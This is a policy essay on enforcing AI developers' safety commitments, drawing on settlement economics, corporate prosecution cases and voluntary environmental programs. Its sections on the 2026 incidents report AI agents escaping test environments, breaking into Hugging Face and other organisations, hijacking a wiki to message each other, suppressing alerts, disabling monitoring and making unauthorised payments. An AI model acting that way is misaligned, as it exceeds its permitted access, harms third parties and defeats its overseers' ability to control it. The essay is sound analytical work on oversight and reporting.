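An agreement is renegotiation-proof if both sides would never prefer replacing it to carrying it out. The threat of a trial fails this test because a trial would cost the two sides a total of 60, which they can save by settling. A penalty that is cheap to impose leaves them less to save. If a breach triggered a preset fine of 70 that cost the enforcer 2 to collect, the enforcer would accept no less than 68. Skipping the reforms would then cost the developer at least 0.6 × 68, or about 41, slightly more than carrying them out.

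Reputation can have the same effect. If a trial were worth an extra 60 to the enforcer because it would lead other companies to keep their settlements, the enforcer would accept nothing below 80, and the two sides would have nothing to gain from a new deal. Better monitoring would also help, because the developer would carry out the reforms if the enforcer caught more than 80% of breaches, even with a new settlement at 50.

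Enforcers now usually reduce the penalty at signing in return for reforms that may not work. Jennings (2021), in *Follow-up Enforcement*, proposes that they give credit only for results the company has demonstrated. In the example, the developer could pay 90 at signing and get 50 back once it had shown that the reforms worked. Keeping its promise would then cost it 80 in total, including the cost of the reforms, while breaking it would cost 90. The enforcer wouldn't need a trial, but it would need to be able to tell whether the reforms worked or only appeared to.

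A company may also decide after signing a settlement to break it because the case against the company has weakened. Grenadier and Grenadier (2024), in *An Equilibrium Model of Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, treat this possibility as a financial option, worth most when the agreement is long and the outcome of a future prosecution is uncertain. Suppose the enforcer in the example always goes to trial after it finds a breach. By the time the reforms are due, the developer's expected loss at trial is equally likely to be 80 or, if witnesses have left, 20. The developer carries out the reforms at a cost of 40 if the case is still strong and skips them at an expected cost of 12 if it isn't, so the promise costs it 26 on average instead of 40. Grenadier and Grenadier conclude that prosecutors must set harsher terms to offset the value of this option, so an agreement can look harsher than a guilty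 plea without being so.

### Microsoft, Facebook and Boeing

In December 2009 Microsoft ended an EU investigation into its tying of Internet Explorer to Windows by promising to show European users a screen offering rival browsers until 2014. The European Commission made the promise binding and imposed no fine. A Windows 7 update left out the screen from May 2011 to July 2012, and 15 million users never saw it, according to the Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). Microsoft blamed a "technical error", as reported in RNZ's *Microsoft fined 561m euros* (2013).

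The Commission opened a new case in July 2012 and fined Microsoft €561 million the following March. It had made 29 commitment decisions under the 2003 competition regulation, and this was its first fine for breaking one. According to Jones Day (2013), the fine was 1.02% of Microsoft's turnover, or about a tenth of the legal maximum. The Commission treated Microsoft's cooperation as a reason for leniency. The browser choice screen had been missing for 14 months before the Commission documented the breach, although anyone with an affected computer could have noticed.

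Facebook's first settlement with the FTC, which became final in 2012, also carried no fine. The FTC had accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook promised to stop misrepresenting its privacy settings, to get consent before overriding them, and to run a privacy program that outside assessors would check every two years. The settlement order was to last 20 years.

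In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order, in part by letting apps collect data about users' friends, and announced a new settlement the same day. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and accepted a new 20-year order that required a privacy committee on its board and regular certifications from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because it protected the company and its executives from further claims. A court approved it in April 2020. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the new order.

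Boeing has signed three deals over one criminal charge. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. The same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement in which Boeing admitted responsibility, according to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Boeing also agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and to build a program to prevent and detect fraud.

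In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce that program, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. This meant Boeing could face prosecution for any federal crime the department knew about. Two months later, Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024, objecting to how the department would choose an independent monitor and to how little say the court would have.

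The judge then set a trial date, but in May 2025 Boeing and prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors promise not to pursue a case. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for victims' families, and safety and quality measures (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025).

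O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but that he couldn't block it just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. Prosecutors had argued that the families of 110 victims either supported a resolution before trial or didn't oppose the agreement, according to an earlier Fortune article (2025). The department can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

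Some of the families had challenged the first agreement because the department negotiated it without consulting them. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that their challenge was premature. It also said that if the government found a breach, the case would go to trial or end in a guilty plea, but neither happened. In March 2026 the same court ruled that the challenge was moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, because Boeing's breach had ended the first agreement.

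The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, attacked the ruling in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The families asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies could exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026). The court refused, Curley reported in May (*5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

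### Why Microsoft was fined and Boeing got a new deal

| | Microsoft | Facebook | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Show users a screen | Be honest about privacy, get consent, run a privacy program | Run an effective anti-fraud program |
| Threat if it broke the promise | Commission fine of up to 10% of turnover | Civil penalties for each violation, through a court | Prosecution, including on the original charge |
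| Result | Fine | Larger penalty and a new order | Rejected plea deal, then a non-prosecution agreement |

The most important difference is probably what each enforcer could do once the company broke its promise. The Commission could fine Microsoft for the missing screen alone, without proving that tying the browser to Windows had been illegal. The Justice Department's main threat was to revive a criminal case. Boeing's earlier admission of responsibility made that case easier to prove, but a trial would still have been expensive and uncertain. Under the AI Act, the Commission may have to reopen the original case, which would put it in a position closer to the Justice Department's.

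Microsoft's promise was also easier to check, because the browser screen either appeared or didn't, and the company admitted that it hadn't. Whether a company has an effective compliance program is a matter of judgment, so its lawyers have much more room to dispute a breach.

A second settlement isn't always cheap, as Facebook's case shows. Facebook paid a far larger share of its revenue than Microsoft did, and it might have faced an even larger penalty in court if a judge had counted violations by the number of users affected. In the game, too, the new payment rises with the loss the company expects at trial. But even the $5 billion payment did not prevent a third dispute. These three cases are also among the best known, so we can't infer much from them about what usually happens after a breach.

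### How often companies break the law again

The Justice Department rarely punishes companies that break their settlements. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* counted 535 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with companies between 1992 and mid-2019, and found seven cases in which the department held a company to account for a breach. The department extended the agreement in four of those cases and prosecuted in three.

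Public Citizen campaigns for tougher enforcement, and its headline figure of about 1% exaggerates the leniency because many of the other companies may have kept their promises. It is fairer to look at the 12 companies that faced a new federal criminal case while an earlier agreement was still in force. According to Public Citizen, none of them suffered any consequence for the apparent breach.

Jennings explains why enforcers hesitate to act on breaches. Monitoring after a settlement often misses new violations, and officials generally prefer bringing new cases to policing old ones. To revoke an agreement, they usually need internal approval and must respect the company's contractual and due process rights. Revocation is also drastic and could hurt employees and shareholders, and avoiding that harm was often one reason for settling.

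The standard example of the harm a conviction can do is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after it went to trial following the Enron scandal. That case may not be typical. *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) cites research on companies convicted between 2001 and 2010, which found none that went out of business because of the conviction. If prosecutors overestimate the danger, they will settle again more often than they need to.

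Public Citizen also found 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after signing an agreement. That number can't be turned into a reliable reoffending rate. Nearly all of the 38 were among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies at some point, and companies of that size have more employees who could break the law and more regulators watching them. The count also leaves out undiscovered crimes.

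Shirley compared companies that signed agreements with companies that pleaded guilty. The sample began with 212 settlements by US public companies from 2001 to 2018, drawn from a registry of federal corporate prosecutions, and the analysis followed each company from its first settlement. Companies that signed agreements were less likely afterwards to face another federal prosecution or an accounting case from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies that pleaded guilty showed no similar decline. But companies with agreements were more likely to break federal, state and local regulations.

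The regulatory violations are probably more informative than the prosecutions. The department that signs an agreement also decides whether to bring the next prosecution, so a decline in prosecutions could reflect reluctance to admit that the agreement had failed. Many other agencies record regulatory violations, and most had no part in the agreement.

Neither result shows that the type of settlement caused the difference. Companies that got agreements were larger than those that pleaded guilty and had different kinds of offences. In Shirley's sample, 84% of prosecutions for financial crimes ended in agreements, while guilty pleas were more common for environmental crimes. Prosecutors don't publish their reasons for choosing an agreement or a plea, so researchers can't fully adjust for those reasons.

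*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) avoids part of this problem by comparing only companies that signed agreements. It covers 193 agreements with listed companies from 2001 to 2019, 59 of which required a government-appointed monitor to work inside the company. While the monitor was there, these companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than the others. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

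Prosecutors were more likely to require a monitor after a severe offence and less likely if the company had reported itself, so the companies with monitors were not a random sample. Gallo and colleagues got similar results when they matched companies on governance and the terms of their agreements. They also checked whether regulators scrutinized companies with monitors less, and found no drop in environmental inspections. The temporary effect therefore looks real, although an unmeasured difference between the companies could still explain some of it.

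### The argument over deferred prosecution

Supporters of these agreements say they can change a company in ways a fine can't. A fine falls mostly on shareholders, while the managers who would have to uncover wrongdoing may benefit from leaving it alone. Prosecutors can use an agreement to require a compliance program, new board members or a monitor. Arlen and Kahan (2017), in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, defend such requirements only for companies whose managers have this conflict of interest, and think prosecutors impose them too widely.

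Arlen also objects to how prosecutors create these duties. According to *Prosecuting Beyond the Rule of Law*, individual prosecutors' offices have broad authority to impose whatever requirements they think appropriate, and a company that breaks one can face criminal punishment. Two companies that committed the same offence could have very different obligations.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor and one of the best-known critics, helped build the registry that Shirley and Gallo and colleagues used. In his 2014 book *Too Big to Jail*, which Jennings quotes, he concluded that it was unclear whether prosecutors took repeat offending by companies seriously. The federal sentencing guidelines also favor companies, because they count an individual's earlier deferred prosecution agreement as part of that person's record but ignore a company's, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on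 the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines*. A company can therefore settle repeatedly and keep a clean record.

Companies also have influence over these deals. Hock and David-Barrett (2022), in *The compliance game*, did qualitative research with people who had taken part in settlement negotiations under US and UK anti-bribery laws. They found that companies presented their compliance programs as signs of good character, and that authorities willingly accepted them as a reason to settle or be lenient. Where the law was ambiguous, companies helped to decide what it meant. The study doesn't show how often a weak program wins a discount. Haugh and McCartney (2024), in *DPA Discounts*, studied more than ten years of agreements in foreign bribery cases and found that prosecutors consistently discounted the penalties.

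A frontier developer could use its safety framework in the same way, pointing to published thresholds, test reports and an internal safety committee as evidence of good faith. Officials without technical staff might struggle to judge whether any of it worked. California can easily check that OpenAI has the committee it agreed to in 2025, but checking how carefully the committee reviews a model would be much harder. A promise that no model will have internet access during a hacking test would be easier to check, like Microsoft's promise about the browser screen, because a single log could prove a breach.

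The evidence on monitors partly backs the supporters' case. A monitor seems to reduce violations during the appointment. The agreements in Gallo and colleagues' sample lasted 30 months on average, which could cover several generations of a frontier developer's models. Gallo and colleagues also found that companies whose monitors had relevant experience or stayed longer tended to make more lasting changes in how they talked about ethics and compliance.

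However, Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitor directly costs a company about 2% of its net income. Companies with monitors also innovated less, as measured by their patents, even after the monitor left. A developer in a close race would presumably bargain hard to avoid one.

A company that tries to renegotiate its settlement after breaking it might well succeed in the United States. In each year from 2019 to 2021, between 59% and 73% of the Justice Department's published agreements and decisions not to prosecute required a monitor or regular reports from the company itself, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). From 2022 to 2025, the yearly share was between 23% and 52%. In 2025 the department also ended several monitorships early, renegotiating settlements that the companies had not breached.

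## Lower penalties for companies that report their own failures

Reducing a company's penalty after the enforcer has already found the breach weakens deterrence. Reducing it because the company reported a breach the enforcer didn't know about can weaken deterrence much less. If the enforcer sets the reduction carefully, companies report their own breaches, their incentive to comply barely changes, and the enforcer saves the cost of finding the breaches.

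### How a reporting discount works

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of enforcement, in which a violator faces a penalty S with probability p. A violator that keeps quiet expects to lose p × S. If one that reports itself pays a fixed amount r, it will report when

**r < p × S**

Before breaking the rule, a company compares its gain, G, with the cheaper of these two outcomes. Breaking the rule pays when

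**G > the smaller of r and p × S**

If the enforcer sets r just below p × S, the smaller amount barely changes, so nearly the same companies break the rule, but now they all report it.

Suppose 100 companies would gain different amounts from a breach, spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the penalty for a breach is 100. The enforcer investigates 40% of the companies that haven't reported, at a cost of 5 each, and always finds a breach if there was one. A violator that doesn't report therefore faces an average penalty of 40.

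| | No discount | Reporters pay 39 | Reporters pay 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that break the rule | 60 | 61 | 80 |
| Companies that report themselves | 0 | 61 | 80 |
| Penalties collected | 2,400 | 2,379 | 1,600 |
| Spending on investigations | 200 | 78 | 40 |

When companies that report themselves pay 39, one more company breaks the rule, and spending on investigations falls by more than half. Another advantage, Kaplow and Shavell point out, is that a company that reports itself pays 39 for certain instead of gambling on 0 or 100.

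When companies that report their own failures pay 20, breaking the rule becomes profitable for 19 more companies. The number of reports rises from 61 to 80, so an enforcer that judged the program by that number might call it a success.

The scheme works only if the enforcer keeps investigating the companies that stay silent. In the example, when the penalty for companies that report is 39, all 39 silent companies have complied, so investigating them finds nothing and looks like a waste of money. But if the enforcer stopped, no company would have a reason to report. Franzoni's settlements have the same weakness. Kaplow and Shavell avoid it by assuming that the enforcer can commit in advance to a rate of investigation.

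Lower penalties give companies little reason to report when detection is unlikely. If the enforcer would find only 2% of breaches, a company that stays silent would pay 2 on average, so it would not pay 3 to report. Even a full waiver could fail, because a report may lose the company customers and lead to private lawsuits. The enforcer can also punish concealment separately. If hiding a breach added 50 to the penalty in the earlier example, a company that stayed silent would pay 60 on average, and the enforcer could charge reporters 59 instead of 39.

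### Punishing a company for what its own monitoring finds

Kaplow and Shavell's model assumes that violators know what they have done, but a large company often doesn't know what its employees have done until it investigates. The penalty it would face affects whether it investigates.

American law has traditionally held companies liable for their employees' wrongdoing whether or not they tried to prevent it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares this rule with newer ones that reduce the penalty for companies that monitor themselves or report wrongdoing. Under the traditional rule, monitoring lowers a company's expected penalties by deterring some wrongdoing, but raises them by exposing more of the wrongdoing that remains. If the increase is larger, the company saves money by monitoring less.

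The same argument can apply to AI agents. Suppose a developer's agents escape from their test environments ten times a year, and outsiders notice one escape. If the penalty is 100 for each known escape, the developer expects to pay 100 a year. A monitoring system would cost 20, reduce the number of escapes to six, and detect 80% of them. The developer would then expect to pay 480 in penalties and 20 for the system, which is 400 more than before, even though there would be four fewer escapes.

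If the developer paid only 10 for each escape that it found and reported, monitoring would cost it 68 in total, and it would install the system. Alternatively, the enforcer could keep the penalty at 100 for developers that monitor and charge those that don't more than 500 for an escape that outsiders discover. Arlen and Kraakman favour mixed rules of this general kind, which keep the company liable but vary the penalty with how well it monitored, reported and cooperated.

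### The Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a similar bargain since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid all of the fine that is based on the violation's seriousness. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. This keeps r at least as high as G in the notation above, so a company can't profit by breaking the rule and then confessing. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that cause serious harm, and reports made after the government or someone else has found the problem.

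A company that uses the policy also commits to policing itself. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) compared facilities that faced different kinds of enforcement to see whether, and when, such commitments led to better compliance. They used data on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, and concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence. In an earlier working paper, the same two researchers found that self-policing helped companies with good records but was unlikely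 to help those with a history of violations, according to strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*.

These companies chose whether to make a promise, and regulators chose which ones to inspect and threaten, so other differences between the facilities may explain part of the pattern. For instance, a regulator probably threatens the companies it already distrusts. Still, the result on inspections suggests a risk in rewarding self-reporting with fewer inspections, because that would remove one of the conditions under which companies tended to keep their promises.

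### What frontier developers must report

Three sets of rules tell frontier developers to report serious incidents, with quite different deadlines.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
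| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

Failing to report is itself a violation of SB 53, so a developer that stays silent risks a further penalty, like the extra penalty for concealment in the example. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so filing one need not damage a developer's reputation.

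The duty covers little, however. State officials said the Hugging Face intrusion didn't meet SB 53's threshold. California therefore relies on developers to volunteer information about most test escapes.

None of these rules sets a discount for a developer that reports its own failure. An attorney general can ask for less than the maximum after a prompt report, and the European Commission must take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine. But a developer has to guess how much these will reduce its penalty, and no enforcer can promise leniency on behalf of the others. Even if California had promised leniency, OpenAI would still have had to answer to the Commission and 15 other states.

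The deadlines also depend on what a developer knows. The EU Code's periods begin when the developer becomes aware of an incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A developer may therefore be able to avoid a deadline by not reading its test logs, which is the incentive that concerned Arlen and Kraakman.

Even a developer that looks for failures may find it hard to say when it became aware of one. In late May 2026, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When the agents' activity crashed an internal software service on July 4, the people leading the response didn't know how significant those earlier signs were. They fixed the service, and testing resumed. Within days, agents had found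 another way onto the internet.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI says that its own security alert led it to the agents on July 19 and that it connected them to Hugging Face the next day. According to the California Attorney General, however, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In either case, Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly before OpenAI did.

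On July 21, OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings and admitted that its models were responsible. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed login details to enter a small number of accounts on other services. The full technical report, published on August 26, included the embarrassing detail that OpenAI already had a monitoring system that could have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but had not been running it on these tests.

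OpenAI's first disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own tests on July 23, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. It told those organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

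The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without the disclosure, they might never have known to change their passwords. Kaplow and Shavell's model counts only savings in enforcement and risk, so it leaves out this benefit to victims. It also leaves out the effect on other developers, which may have been the most valuable result of OpenAI's report.

Anthropic's first account was incomplete. Its search had missed a set of test runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had been told they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed, and that the models had disregarded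 evidence that the targets were real. An enforcer that punished every mistake in an early report would encourage developers to delay reporting until their lawyers were certain. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that risk.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | July 20 | Hugging Face on July 16, then OpenAI on July 21 |
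| OpenAI, German wiki | Spring | Weeks before September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters on September 4 |
| OpenAI, cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | OpenAI in October |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | July 24 | Anthropic on July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic in September |

Authorities acted fairly quickly. The Commission sent formal requests for information on August 24, which was 34 days after OpenAI's disclosure and 25 days after Anthropic's. California sued OpenAI 118 days after the company's disclosure.

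### Incidents that companies did not volunteer

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and used it as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) based its account on outside research and two people familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

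OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web. The company replied that it had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and the wiki as a research finding. It also said that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's instructions or intentions. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU Code, which has reporting deadlines. But the Code covers only serious incidents, and the takeover of an abandoned wiki may not qualify.

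Twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six incident reports. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), most had happened in May or June, but OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. In one incident, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found.

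The longest list, the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to California, came out through the state's investigation. OpenAI had made 27 incidents public. The difference suggests that a voluntary policy leaves a lot to the developer's judgment about what to publish. It doesn't show that OpenAI hid more than 50 serious incidents, because the two figures may not count the same things.

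Outside testers can find incidents too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Researchers, journalists, employees and government testers raise the chance that a concealed incident will come out, and therefore the penalty a developer would accept in order to report first. But each of the incidents they discovered left traces outside the company or involved people willing to talk, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how many incidents remain unknown to everyone, including the developer.

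### Acting on disclosures, or excusing them

California's suit gives other developers a reason to be less candid. Boone reports that the state cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as OpenAI's research on how hard capable models are to supervise. The state could have sued over Hugging Face without either document. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation traffic, which will presumably uncover more incidents that a plaintiff could cite. A rival might decide to monitor less or keep fewer records to avoid creating such evidence.

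So far the disclosures have continued. OpenAI went from six reports in September to 27 disclosed incidents by mid-November, while both the Commission and California were investigating it. Anthropic published its fourth incident after receiving the Commission's request. This is only weak evidence that enforcement does not reduce candour, because both companies knew that outsiders were looking for incidents and might publish first, and because less than three weeks have passed since the suit. California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give state investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, so a company may publish reports steadily without being fully open.

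Excusing every disclosed incident would be worse for deterrence. In the original compliance example, a breach was worth 50 and cost 20 outside the case, and the expected penalty was 50 for a developer that broke its commitment and 10 for one that kept it. Developers would report a breach if doing so brought the penalty below 50, and breach would remain unprofitable as long as reporters paid more than 40. If reporting removed the penalty completely, a breach would cost only 10 more than compliance and leave the developer 40 better off. A developer could then save money on containment and avoid the penalty by publishing a thorough report after an incident.

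The case for leniency is also much stronger when a company reports something that others were unlikely to discover. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face was already investigating the attack and might well have traced it, so OpenAI would probably get no credit under the EPA's policy. Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, and without its report they and the authorities were unlikely to learn what had happened. That justifies a larger reduction in the penalty for reporting, though it doesn't excuse the poor checks that left the tests connected to the internet.

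As of early December 2026, California has sued OpenAI but not Anthropic. A developer could conclude that volunteering an unknown incident earns some protection, or only that the state chose the more serious attack. Short and Toffel's results suggest that close inspection matters at least as much as which explanation is correct. OpenAI adopted its reporting policy under heavy pressure, which made companies in their study less likely to follow through. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI follows the policy only by comparing what it publishes with what its logs contain.

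## Voluntary commitments when competitors can break theirs

A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment may face little threat from any enforcer. Its decision then depends mostly on the other two terms in the compliance condition: G, what it gains from the breach, and R, what it loses in customers, staff and reputation. Competitors affect both. If a rival skips its safety tests, a developer that finishes its own may lose the lead, so G rises. If every company cuts corners on safety, customers have no safer alternative, so R falls.

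In the original example, G was 50, R was 20 and enforcement added 40 to the loss from a breach, so the developer kept its commitment. Suppose those numbers hold only while its rival does the same. If the rival breaks its commitment, G rises to 70 and R falls to 10. The developer would then gain 70 and lose 50 from a breach, so it breaks its commitment too. Two outcomes are stable, one in which both developers keep their commitments and one in which neither does. A sanction of just over 75 would deter the first breach, but deterring the second once the first had happened would take more than 150.

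### Promises made to avoid a law

Companies often make voluntary commitments because they expect something worse if they don't. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator and a polluter bargaining over how much the polluter will clean up, when both know that the legislature might pass a law if they fail to agree. The polluter's promise depends on how likely the law is and which side has the bargaining power.

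In a hypothetical example, a developer can do up to ten units of safety work, and x units cost it x² and benefit the public by 20x. A proposed law would require all ten units, costing the developer 100 and benefiting the public by 200. If the law has a 36% chance of passing, the developer expects to lose 36 without a deal, so it will promise up to six units, which also cost 36. The regulator subtracts the developer's costs from the public's benefit. It expects a net gain of 36 from waiting for the law, and would get the same from a promise of only two units.

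| Chance that the law passes | Least the regulator will accept | Most the developer will promise | Average outcome without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2 units | 6 units | 3.6 units |
| 64% | 4 units | 8 units | 6.4 units |

The public gets two units of safety work if the developer can make a final offer, and six if the regulator can. Two units is less than the legislature would have delivered on average. A stronger threat raises both figures. In Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a companion paper, a strong enough threat can produce the ideal amount of clean-up, though it may not. In the example, if obeying a law cost 25% more than doing the same work voluntarily, the developer would be willing to promise all ten units once the law was 80% likely.

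The threat of legislation can also fade after a company makes its promise. If the chance of a law drops from 36% to 4%, a developer that promised six units would agree to no more than two. The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Since then, a new administration has rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and Congress has passed no frontier AI law. The federal threat that existed when the companies made their commitments has mostly gone, though the threat from state legislatures has grown.

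Companies can weaken the threat of legislation by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models the chance of a law as the result of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. In that model, the two sides always reach an agreement that leaves society better off and is more efficient than the threatened law. However, society gains only if the polluter keeps the agreement.

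When several companies are involved, each may hope the others will do enough to prevent regulation. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates this with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The regulator wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 a unit if the firms don't do so voluntarily. Each cell shows firm 1's profit, then firm 2's.

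| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If one firm takes part, the other earns more by staying out. The participating firm would still rather meet the target alone and earn $84 than pay the tax and earn $64. The industry therefore meets its target, but one firm carries the whole burden and the total cost of cutting pollution is higher than under the tax. Dawson and Segerson get a similar result for larger industries, where some firms take part and the rest free-ride. If the regulator sets a tougher target of 12 units, a firm that acts alone earns $36, the same as under the tax, so both may stay out.

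This result doesn't carry over well to AI. If one chemical company doesn't cut its emissions, another can make up for it by cutting twice as much. But a developer can't make a rival's model safer by testing its own model twice, although it can share what it learns. A voluntary scheme for dangerous AI models therefore needs to include nearly every company that could build such a model. In *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, Segerson (2018) cites several scholars who argue that voluntary schemes work best with a strong regulatory threat behind them.

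### The chemical industry's promises

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary program, has a long record that researchers can study. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and during the program's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

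King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and measured whether each plant polluted more or less than expected for its size and line of business. About 1,500 companies owned the plants, and 130 to 160 of those companies were members.

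Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the program. Members then improved no faster than other companies, and in some tests they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but too few companies joined or left during the period for this test to reveal much. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report great progress that the program had not caused.

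The comparison could be biased because companies chose whether to join. If they joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, the program would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used conditions at a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. If the company joins as a result, its Louisiana plant enters the program for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

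They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership cancelled about four years of progress. The method assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, which it easily might. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and measured pollution relative to plant size. It found no reduction on average and an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution in some tests. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that the program helped.

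From 2005, members had to get independent certification, but this did not clearly fix the problem. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certifiers can confirm that a company has the procedures a code requires, but they can't check its pollution against a limit if the code doesn't set one.

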